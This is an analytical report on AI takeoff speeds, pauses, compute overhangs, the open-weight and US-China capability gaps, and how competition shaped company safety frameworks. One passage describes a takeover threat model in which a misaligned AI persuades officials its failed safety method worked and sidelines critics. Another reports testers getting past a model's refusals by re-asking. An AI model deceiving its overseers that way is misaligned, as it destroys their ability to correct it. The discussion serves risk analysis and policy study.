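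In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano said a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it could do, and then one day became willing. So a ban on AI-assisted research gains time while it lasts, but lifting it all at once could be dangerous. Amodei's proposed waiting period between generations of models avoids part of this problem, because developers would still use each model but would have to start later.

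Christiano describes a steady acceleration in which AI at some point doubles the productivity of the whole research community, then doubles it again perhaps six months later, again three months after that, and so on. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole series takes two years. If developers start this process a year earlier, every later step also comes a year earlier.

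Yudkowsky objected that nobody knows how to measure the speed of "the entire field". He pointed out that if human gatekeepers slow research down enough, AI might never double the overall speed of research, and Christiano's warning sign would never appear. Christiano agreed that he would have been wrong in that case. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones but grows without limit if each produces 1.001. On this view, dangerous AI could arrive without years of mediocre AI assistance first.

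### What has happened since 2024

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into one index of what the best models can do. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until 2024 and then by about 15 points a year.

Larger budgets and new training methods are more likely causes of this speed-up than AI accelerating its own development. One skeptic points out that the index began rising faster at least 18 months before AI programming tools became good enough to help researchers much. If larger budgets did cause part of the speed-up, commercial success has already made today's systems arrive earlier than they otherwise would have.

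The better tools may be speeding up research without this showing in the index. New gains may be getting harder to find, and researchers may need the extra help just to maintain the same pace. The amount of research needed to gain a point on the index also varies. In the example with fourteen years of work, too, there would be little visible effect at this stage, because an AI that does 10% of the work speeds it up by only about 11%.

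AI may automate AI research well before it automates the rest of the economy. Davidson's central estimate of about three years from 20% automation to full automation is for the whole economy. For AI research and development alone, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives only a 30% chance that the same change takes less than three years. Davidson expects AI to take over research tasks first, so the period for research starts earlier. People who wait to prepare until AI does a fifth of all office work will find that it already does more than a fifth of AI research.

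### Six months now for three months later

If a slow takeoff leaves people less time before it begins, they need a way to compare time before the takeoff with time during it. A commenter on *Short timelines* proposed an exchange rate for a pause in AI development, guessing that better algorithms matter about as much as better chips, so that a pause effectively trades "6 months now for 3 months later".

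The reasoning seems to be that chips keep improving during a pause while work on algorithms stops, so half of normal progress continues unseen. When a six-month pause ends, developers quickly catch up on three months of progress. The pause therefore gives people six more months with today's AI but three fewer with the more powerful systems that come next.

More generally, if a fraction *f* of normal progress continues during a pause, each month gained now costs *f* months later. The pause is worthwhile only if

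*v* < 1 / *f*

where *v* is how many months before takeoff one month during takeoff is worth. At *f* = 0.5, the pause is a bad deal if later months are worth more than twice as much. Another commenter on a pause thought algorithms would also improve almost as fast as usual, because existing models already earn enough to keep researchers busy. If *f* is 0.9, the pause is a bad deal once later months are worth even 11% more.

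The extra value of time during takeoff is also a guess. One commenter valued it at ten times earlier time for alignment research, because researchers seemed stuck before GPT-3.5 and some of their early assumptions turned out to be wrong. At that rate, the three months lost during takeoff are worth thirty earlier months, and only six were gained. If capabilities research teaches people something about safety, a pause also means they know less when AI reaches the dangerous level.

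But later months are so valuable mainly because researchers can then experiment on powerful systems. Governments can start negotiating before those systems exist, and negotiations take years however useful the evidence is. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning about the ozone layer. In the table's last comparison, the fast takeoff leaves fourteen years to prepare and the slow takeoff leaves only nine. Later months are also worth less if developers spend little of them on safety.

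The losses from a pause also depend on what people pause. *f* would be much lower if governments slowed chip production as well as model training, and if *f* were close to zero, a pause would cause almost no losses later. A commenter thought slowing chip production could be easier than coordinating on software, since advanced chips depend on a fragile supply chain across several countries, and a few of the companies or governments involved could slow everyone down.

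The case for moving quickly now is strongest when a lot of unused computing power would otherwise build up, moving quickly brings superintelligence forward only slightly, and people would make good use of the extra months during takeoff.

### Starting sooner doesn't always slow takeoff

Even if slow takeoffs start sooner, starting sooner wouldn't necessarily make takeoff slow, though people sometimes infer that it would. If all the technical progress of the next century happened tonight, superintelligence would arrive tomorrow, in the fastest takeoff possible. If everyone instead fell asleep for twenty years and then carried on where they had left off, takeoff would come twenty years later and last just as long.

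The effect depends on which part of the process speeds up. Releasing a useful product early may bring forward the start of takeoff, while building many more chip factories may mostly bring forward the end by removing a limit that would have slowed the final stages. Critics made this point about Altman's efforts to raise money for chip factories, because he had earlier defended short timelines as a way to avoid a compute overhang.

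Another commenter on the *Short timelines* post argued that companies can choose whether to accelerate, but nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. The commenter imagined two worlds. In the first, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so the chance of survival is 0% if companies accelerate and 1% if they don't. In the second, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, so accelerating raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is 25% if companies accelerate and 3% if they don't.

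With those numbers, companies should accelerate unless they are about 98% sure they are in the first world. But that threshold depends almost entirely on the jump from 5% to 50%, which is a guess. If accelerating raised the chance of survival in the second world only from 5% to 6%, holding back would be better whenever the first world was more likely. If accelerating lowered that chance, because the time before takeoff was worth more than the commenter assumed, holding back would be better in both worlds.

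### The point of no return

The comparisons so far assume that people can keep preparing until superintelligence arrives. Kokotajlo questions this in his argument against using economic growth to measure timelines and takeoff speeds. He says the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thinks it could easily come years before world output starts growing noticeably faster.

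Speeding up the whole economy takes a long time. Companies have to design new products and robots, test them, build factories and displace established competitors, and AI has to become cheaper than the people it replaces. But seizing political power might take only one AI system, even one that costs a million dollars a day to run. Kokotajlo points out that Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years.

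A misaligned AI might not need to seize power at first. It could win by neutralizing the people who might stop it, who were a small group of researchers when he wrote. If the safety method used on the AI had failed, the AI would only have to persuade officials that the method had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Many respected people would probably already be saying the same. People could also pass the point of no return without such an AI, for example if AI propaganda made it much harder to agree on what was true, or if rival governments kept their best systems secret and off the market.

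Economists have found that growth often lags behind new technology. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt write in their textbook *The Economics of Growth* that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can lower output at first, because companies have to pay to reorganize around them.

Kokotajlo's main historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world output did not accelerate much until about 1850. If AI followed a similar course, people might lose control while the growth figures still looked normal.

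A commenter replied that things were already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had grown by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast for the time, and then by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. The commenter compared this to a modern economy doubling in fifteen years and then in seven, with strange things happening during the second doubling. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought. He had already warned that his arguments weren't conclusive and that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerated.

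If he is right, the safest years of a slow takeoff may pass before anyone notices it. Suppose that in the slow takeoff from 2032 to 2040, the point of no return comes in 2034 and growth visibly speeds up in 2035. Only the first two of those eight years are then useful for preparing, and people who wait for the growth figures miss both. Counting from 2026, the world has eight useful years to prepare, compared with at least thirteen in the fast takeoff that starts in 2039.

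Christiano remained unconvinced when he and Kokotajlo discussed the argument. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expects economic growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because companies will be able to develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier technologies. Each generation of products could then affect the economy in the months or years before a much better one arrives.

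## Views on which the answer depends on circumstances

Some writers think neither a slow nor a fast takeoff is safer in every case. Their answers depend on when takeoff begins, why it is slow and what people do while it lasts.

### An exchange from 2023

*Are short timelines actually bad?* (2023) tentatively agrees with Altman that short timelines with a slow takeoff are the safest combination. Early investment in AI may have slowed the takeoff by leaving less unused computing power, so the post leans against going back in time to prevent the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind. But it favors slowing AI down in 2023, on the grounds that takeoff had already begun. Researchers could by then study deception in models at the level of GPT-3, and faster progress would leave them less time to do so. The post is less certain about stopping completely for five years.

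One commenter tentatively preferred long timelines with a fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, developers can learn by trial and error, which makes accidents less likely, but competition puts more pressure on them to release unsafe systems. The commenter worried most about this pressure and about the chance that nobody would solve the technical problem in time. Long timelines give people more time to solve it, and a fast takeoff shortens the period of competition.

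This preference makes most sense if researchers can do much of the technical work in advance, and the post gives some reasons to think they can. Researchers who study how models work internally have learned from models small enough to run on a laptop, and because each result builds on earlier ones, the work takes years however many people join in. *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* presents the opposing argument, which is close to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's point about nearsighted research. Before the 2020s, hardly anyone expected the most powerful AI systems to be language models. If the next surprise is as large, most of the useful research will happen in the last few years before AGI, whether those years come soon or late.

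A second commenter replied that a slow takeoff also produces warning shots, which give governments and companies clearer evidence of the danger and so should improve governance and reduce the pressure to rush. The first commenter agreed but didn't expect this to outweigh the extra time for competition, though they weren't confident.

The second commenter also thought "slower takeoff" was too broad a term, because it matters which part of the takeoff people slow down. Slowing the last stretch before serious danger seemed much more valuable than slowing an earlier one, and the first commenter agreed. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen similarly lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among widely used concepts that he thinks are bad, partly because they are so unclear.

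Suppose two slow takeoffs each last four years. In the first, AI spends three years at the level of a competent office worker and one year just below the level at which it could cause a catastrophe. In the second, it spends one year at the office-worker level and three years just below the catastrophic level. The second takeoff gives developers three times as long to test systems that closely resemble the dangerous one, but it also gives rivals three times as long to copy those systems, during the period when developers have the most reason to race.

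### Slow by nature or slow by restraint

A takeoff can be slow because AI is hard to improve or because people hold it back. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* uses "slowing" only in the second sense, for any scenario in which people develop superintelligence more slowly than they would have by default. That includes coordinated pauses and safety policies that companies adopt for themselves.

The arguments about many rivals and racing apply mainly to takeoffs that are slow because the technology is hard, even though every developer is working as fast as it can. If developers have agreed to slow down and can check that the others are complying, each loses much less ground by taking time to test its models. The agreement could also require them to guard their models against theft.

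Restraint by one developer doesn't have these advantages. If a leader that is six months ahead pauses for four, its lead shrinks to two months and the race becomes closer. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a related objection that people raise to slowing down. They argue that if safety advocates criticize companies for advancing AI, they will mostly discourage the most careful ones, and reckless companies will reach advanced AI first.

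Even an agreement among all developers can narrow the gap between rivals if it limits only the most capable systems. Suppose four developers agree not to go beyond the leader's current level for two years, and the other three are 3, 9 and 18 months behind. All four will have reached that level by the time the limit ends. Without a further agreement, they will then resume the race from the same point.

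Other dangers depend less on why takeoff is slow. A limit on new models doesn't stop companies from replacing staff with the models they already have, so gradual disempowerment could continue during a pause. Complacency is less likely at first, because people who have just agreed to hold back a profitable technology are evidently still worried about it. But they might stop worrying after several quiet years and let the agreement lapse. Developers could then speed up very quickly, which would be unlikely if progress had been slow because the technology was hard to improve.

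### Can a pause make the takeoff faster?

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* argues that pausing the wrong kind of work could make the eventual takeoff faster. In the model, AI capability depends on training spending, computing power per dollar, and software efficiency, which is the capability developers get from each unit of computing power. Each of the three has a fixed reserve of improvements left, measured in factors of ten. Takeoff begins when total capability reaches a set level and ends when developers have used up all three reserves.

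Takeoff always begins at the same level, so developers who have used less of one reserve by then must have used more of another. The software reserve is the largest. Once AI does the research, it can also use up this reserve fastest, because software can improve before anyone builds more chips or data centers.

Suppose eight tenfold improvements are possible in software and six in spending and hardware, and takeoff begins after any six of the fourteen. Without a pause, developers make three of each kind, leaving five in software and three in spending and hardware. If software research pauses for a while but spending and hardware continue to advance, developers might make one improvement in software and five in the other areas, leaving seven and one. Eight remain in both cases, but if AI can achieve 30% of the remaining software improvements in the first month of takeoff and only 3% of the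 others, capability rises that month by about 1.6 tenfold improvements without the pause and about 2.1 with it.

Heavy spending also allows for more AI researchers, because a larger training computer can run more of them, as in Davidson's scenario. In the model, a hundred times the spending allows ten times as many copies, but these produce only about three times as much research because they are clones of one another.

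The main runs compare a baseline with a case in which developers use up the spending reserve three times as fast before takeoff. The writer didn't simulate a pause in software research directly, but expects it to have similar effects. The faster spending raises the maximum speed of takeoff from 25.5 to 28 tenfold improvements a year without the effect of extra copies, and from 24 to 52 with it. So almost all of the danger comes from the extra copies, and a pause would add many of them only if companies kept building much larger supercomputers while software research stopped.

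The writer calls these figures "much more illustrative than predictive". The writer spent 33 hours on the post and chose several parameters somewhat arbitrarily, including two that make takeoff start near 2040. When the writer raised investment growth in Davidson's more detailed model, takeoff also became faster, but they didn't think this was enough to confirm the result.

The model casts doubt on the idea that spending heavily now would use up the overhang and soften the takeoff. Its writer believed something like this before building the model. But the result holds only if takeoff begins before spending reaches its limit. If spending would have reached that limit before takeoff anyway, investing earlier doesn't change the speed of takeoff and gives people more time to study capable models.

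A commenter thought the model underestimated the benefits of spending quickly. The reserve of unused spending is constant in the model, but the commenter believed it doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips, so spending early gives it less time to grow. In the 2023 discussion, another commenter had similarly argued that faster progress smooths takeoff only if it comes from greater spending, so companies could still try to slow AI down by publishing less of their research.

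That is nearly the opposite of what the model implies. The disagreement is about whether developers could draw more suddenly on unused computing power or on better software. If it is computing power, they should use it early and hold back software research, but if it is software, they should continue that research and hold back spending.

The model also implies that open-weight models might make takeoff slower. Outside researchers who can't afford large training runs tend to work on software instead, so an active open-source community might use up some of the software reserve before takeoff. But open-weight models would also give more people access to powerful AI, including some who would misuse it.

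The model estimates only the fastest takeoff that the technology allows. It doesn't cover total risk, or the safety research that is lost when takeoff starts earlier. As one commenter pointed out, the technology determines the actual speed only if nobody controls development. People who can coordinate may be able to go far more slowly, and a pause might help them gain that control. Suppose a pause doubles the possible speed of takeoff but leaves inspectors in place who limit developers to a tenth of that speed. Takeoff is then five times slower than it would have been without the pause. If the pause collapses and leaves no inspectors, takeoff could be twice as fast as it would have been without the pause.

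### Forethought on timelines and takeoff

Altman expected a slow takeoff to be more likely if AGI came early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, predicts slower takeoffs if AI comes later. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

A later takeoff would probably also be slower, for two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or helping to produce more of them. Software improves fastest, and AI will probably automate the faster processes first, so an early takeoff would rely mainly on software, while a later one is more likely to rely on chip factories. Second, if each improvement is difficult or expensive, AI will take longer both to reach the human level and to go beyond it.

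Forethought's second reason is compatible with Altman's view, because it concerns what people could infer about the technology from a late start, while he was talking about the effects of starting early. If AI is hard to build, people can expect both a late start and a slow takeoff. But delaying an easy technology doesn't make it harder to build, and may let unused computing power build up. So even if late takeoffs tend to be slow, a pause wouldn't necessarily produce a slow one.

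Forethought thinks an AI takeover is more likely in a fast takeoff, partly because bootstrapping works less well when capabilities rise quickly, and so does using weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones and protect important computer systems from attack. A slow takeoff also makes it more likely that institutions will have human-level AI workers to help them respond. Forethought tentatively expects wide use of AI before takeoff to do more good than harm, although it could help more people develop biological weapons.

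On the other hand, the years before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous. Weaker AI could make engineered pandemics more likely, and great powers might fight for fear of what a rival will do with superintelligence. If these dangers added up to 1% a year, the risk over eight years would be about 7.7%, compared with 1% for a single year. Forethought's two sets of estimates suggest a smaller effect. In one set, the chance of avoiding such catastrophes over roughly the next century is 97% if AI automates its own research by 2027 and 95% if it does so by 2045. In the other, the chances are 98.5% and 95.5%.

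The date can also matter for reasons that have little to do with speed. The table gives one of the two sets of estimates for extreme concentration of power, in which a handful of people control most of the world's resources. All the figures are guesses that apply only if people avoid an AI takeover.

| AI research fully automated by | Chance of a coup in the US, if the US dominates | Chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage | Chance of extreme concentration of power |
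|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| 2035 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| 2045 | 7% | 50% | 25% |

A coup in the United States becomes less likely with time, partly because later takeoffs are likely to be slower. But China becomes more likely to lead, and the estimates put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about even if it does. The total risk is therefore lowest for the middle date. In the 2023 exchange, the second commenter also thought that the effect of earlier AI on China's position depended on when AI would otherwise arrive. The effect would be important if AI was otherwise thirty years away, but much smaller if it was ten. The first commenter worried more about a race between American companies, because they seemed to be several years ahead of China and much closer to one another.

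### When the verdict changes

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a fast takeoff has a 30% chance of ending in a sudden loss of control to AI and an independent 5% chance of a diffuse catastrophe. The chance of at least one of them is

1 − (0.70 × 0.95) = 33.5%

In a slow takeoff, the extra time might halve the chance of losing control from 30% to 15%, while wider use of AI raises the chance of a diffuse catastrophe to 20%. The combined risk is then 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 32%, slightly lower than the fast takeoff's 33.5%. But if the chance of a diffuse catastrophe is 25%, the combined risk rises to 36.25% and the slow takeoff is more dangerous. The two are equally dangerous when that chance is about 21.8%, and nobody can estimate these risks that precisely.

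The answer also depends on how likely AI is to escape control in a fast takeoff. Suppose a slow takeoff always halves that risk and raises the risk of a diffuse catastrophe from 5% to 20%. Someone who puts the fast-takeoff risk of losing control at 60% gets a total risk of 62% for the fast takeoff and 44% for the slow one. Someone who puts it at 10% gets 14.5% for the fast takeoff and 24% for the slow one. So two people can agree on the effects of a slow takeoff and still disagree about whether it is safer, because one of them thinks alignment is harder.

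These examples assume that the two disasters are independent and equally bad. They also assume answers to three factual questions without stating them. The next table identifies these questions by changing one assumption at a time.

| Illustrative case | Sudden loss of control | Diffuse catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 30% | 5% | 33.5% |
| Slow takeoff | 15% | 20% | 32% |
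| Slow, and competition weakens safety | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Slow, and early failures bring a strong response | 15% | 10% | 23.5% |
| Slow, and nobody uses the extra time for safety | 30% | 20% | 44% |

Close competition can make a slow takeoff more dangerous than a fast one even if it weakens safety only modestly. In the third row, it does this by cancelling only a third of the slow takeoff's reduction in the risk of losing control.

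Whether people respond to failures matters most for the risk of diffuse catastrophe, because many of its causes would be visible for years. In the fourth row, people repair enough of the damage to halve that risk, which makes the slow takeoff clearly safer.

Developers also have to spend the extra time on safety. If they spend it only on making AI more capable, the risk of losing control may stay at 30%, and people still face the added risk of a diffuse catastrophe.

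## How close are the developers, and does closeness weaken safety?

Competition makes a slow takeoff dangerous only if developers are close to one another and being close makes them less careful. Researchers have measured how close developers are in several ways. There is much less evidence about how careful they are, and most of it comes from the companies themselves.

### Open-weight and closed models

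Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its capabilities index and found the last date on which the leading model wasn't clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled test results. It considered the leading model clearly better unless the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

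Under a stricter test, which requires the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap is six months. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so by this test Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the day it came out.

The average difference in scores was 8 points. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, frontier scores take a little over six months to rise that much, which fits the stricter estimate better. Epoch says the true gap may be larger because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and because the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

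The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far the leading open-weight models trail the best closed models in cyberattack skills. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February.

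The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack without help. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either cyber skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders.

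These results came too early to show whether open-weight models would match the large jump in cyber ability that AISI saw in two closed models in April 2026. Later figures suggest that open-weight models didn't match it quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's July model well below the newest frontier models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's separate cyber index. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so these figures don't prove that the gap has widened since July.

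The most recent general figure for the lag is shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

The lag between closed and open models matters to the argument from many rivals because it gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and remove its safeguards. The price of running these models adds little to that time. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its networks cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, though V4 Pro didn't get as far.

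### The United States and China

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between the US and China is largely the same as the gap between closed and open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The longest gap was the fourteen months China took to pass GPT-4, in May 2024. Comparing this average directly with Epoch's May 2026 figure for open-weight models would be misleading, because Epoch used a stricter rule here, treating models as equal if they were within one point of each other.

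Estimates of how far a single model trails the frontier can differ by a factor of two or more. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated about eight months. AISI found it five months behind on short cyber tasks and more than seven on long ones. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to report a small gap, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. But CAISI also used private tests, on which open-weight models tend to do worse, so DeepSeek and CAISI could both be reporting honestly.

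People don't agree on the trend either. CAISI saw the gap widening, while an index by the company Artificial Analysis showed it roughly steady. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the gap had shrunk to 3% from 15% earlier in the year. The 3% is a difference in scores on one benchmark, 81.1 against 83.4, and converting it into months would require knowing when an American model first scored 81.1. Scores also bunch together as models approach the top of a test. On Artificial Analysis's broader index in late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American model 65, a difference of 28%.

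Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the source of those scores, says the lag could grow to nine months. The United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centers elsewhere in Asia. American developers have also made it harder to train a model on a stronger model's output, a practice called distillation. Several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

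### The companies at the front

The race argument depends at least as much on the distances between the leading companies, because they are the ones deciding how long to test the most powerful systems. Epoch's data from late May 2026 include these models:

| Developer | Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
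| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

About four points separate the four American companies, equivalent to three to four months of progress at the recent rate. The ranges overlap so much that the companies' order is uncertain.

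The lead also changes often. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days from March 2023. Between the end of that lead and June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 leading models, which each led for less than 100 days, with a median of about seven weeks. But Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change, however small, and it counts models, not companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in 2024 and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so Epoch counts two short leads even though the same company was ahead for more than six months.

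The developers are close in calendar time, but whether they are close in power depends on how fast AI is improving, as Kokotajlo argued. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, a developer six months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's. If it doubles every four months, that falls to about a third.

Rapid progress may also be the reason the gaps are short. A follower that is always one generation of models behind is a year behind if a new generation comes out every twelve months, but only four months behind if one comes out every four months. Fast progress also leaves less time for testing between releases, so short gaps and hurried testing could appear together without one causing the other.

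### Testing and release decisions

Direct evidence of developers testing less because of a rival is scarce. The best-known example is a Financial Times report from April 2025. People who had worked on OpenAI's safety tests said that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was then preparing to launch. They blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

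This fits the race argument, because OpenAI was far ahead when it tested GPT-4 and had several close rivals by 2025. But these are only two data points, and much else changed between them. Automated tests can do in a day what used to take people weeks, and a model that differs only slightly from the previous one may need less checking. The number of days is also a poor measure of how many dangerous faults the testers missed.

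Google is a similar example, but of a company that had suddenly fallen behind. A few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept in releasing AI products. Google had been holding back comparable systems, partly out of concern for its reputation. The timing makes competition a likely cause. Still, the risks at issue were mostly false or offensive answers, and a company might take more chances with those than with a system that could help someone build a weapon.

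Today's followers seem to have weaker safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as a few months behind on capability and far behind on safety. AISI says safeguards barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Closeness may not be the cause here. Anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, whether its developer is three years behind or well ahead. To isolate the effect of competition, someone would have to compare similar companies that release models the same way but face different amounts of competitive pressure, and there are too few frontier developers for that.

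### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a company changing its rules with rivals in mind. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more dangerous models, and promised to pause if it didn't have them. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, drops that promise.

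Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic would still consider delaying development if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was serious, but without such a lead it no longer commits to stopping. It reasons that if careful developers stop alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

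This is very close to the race model, in which the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. It is better evidence than a coincidence of dates, because Anthropic itself named competition as a reason. But Anthropic also said that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had become less willing to regulate, and that a single company could hardly achieve the strictest safeguards on its own. Some of these reasons would have applied even if Anthropic had been two years ahead.

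The original pledge was also less firm than it sounds. The 2024 version already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to act. Nobody knows whether the company would have kept a promise to pause if pausing became expensive. If not, version 3 is partly just more honest about what Anthropic would have done anyway.

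### Clauses about rivals in other frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explicitly allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

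Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is milder. It describes its measures partly as recommendations for the industry, and says they may protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. That explains why Google might reconsider its measures if others did less, but doesn't specify when it would.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if criminals can already get a dangerous capability from one company, a second company adds less risk by offering it too. But one careless developer can loosen the rules for several careful ones. Suppose two companies have safeguards that stop 95% of attempts at misuse, and a third releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 40%. If the rule only requires the first two to stay better than the worst, both could go down to 50%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether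 the condition was met.

The clauses show that companies foresee the pressure and want the option to respond, but not how often any company will use it. Takeoff speed matters here because OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival releases a system. A takeoff of a few weeks might include no such release, while one lasting years would include many.

### Calls for restraint

Competitors also made some public attempts at joint restraint in 2026. In July, AI company employees published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

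Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive. He implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. His view matters because, if restraint has to be collective, one well-funded company three or four months behind the leaders can undo it.

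A company that invites evaluators in gives up some secrecy and convenience but can keep training at full speed. Letting them in could still make a later slowdown easier, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested, because rivals would find out sooner if a company cheated.

The waiting period between model generations that Amodei proposed in November does involve a delay. Anthropic is starting with 14 days instead of the 60 to 90 he wants for the industry, roughly what one would expect from a company with close rivals. Leading models have typically stayed on top of Epoch's index for about seven weeks, so 14 days is less than a third of a typical lead, while 60 days is longer than the lead itself. Anthropic is giving up more by postponing its next model's training until January.

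These steps are evidence against the strongest form of the race argument, that a company with close rivals never gives up time for safety. But the strength of this evidence depends partly on the companies' word, and a developer that is short of chips or behind schedule could present an ordinary delay as caution. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters has reported that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Outsiders could easily mistake a delay like that for restraint.

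Competition may also have kept developers from slowing down much more than they did. Nobody can observe what the same companies would have done in 2026 without close rivals, and the incidents they had that year could also explain any caution they showed.

### How large a lead would be enough?

Amodei writes in his essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because otherwise the Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep that lead as large as possible.

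In the simplest model, the size of a lead determines how long the leading developers can slow down before others catch up. If American companies are seven months ahead and go at half speed while China continues at its current pace, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after fourteen months. A four-month lead would be gone after eight months. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend on American models for part of their progress, since they would then slow down too.

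In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that Americans would ever use a lead over China to slow down. Several people she spoke to in Washington wanted a larger lead so that they would feel comfortable slowing down, but none could say how large it had to be. She thinks the policies meant to hold China back imply that a larger lead is always better.

She argues that people's beliefs about China matter more than the measured gap. People who think China is close behind point to its electricity supply, which is about twice that of the United States. But Chinese developers are mainly short of advanced chips and memory, which electricity can't replace. People also point to well-known researchers who have returned to China, but of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

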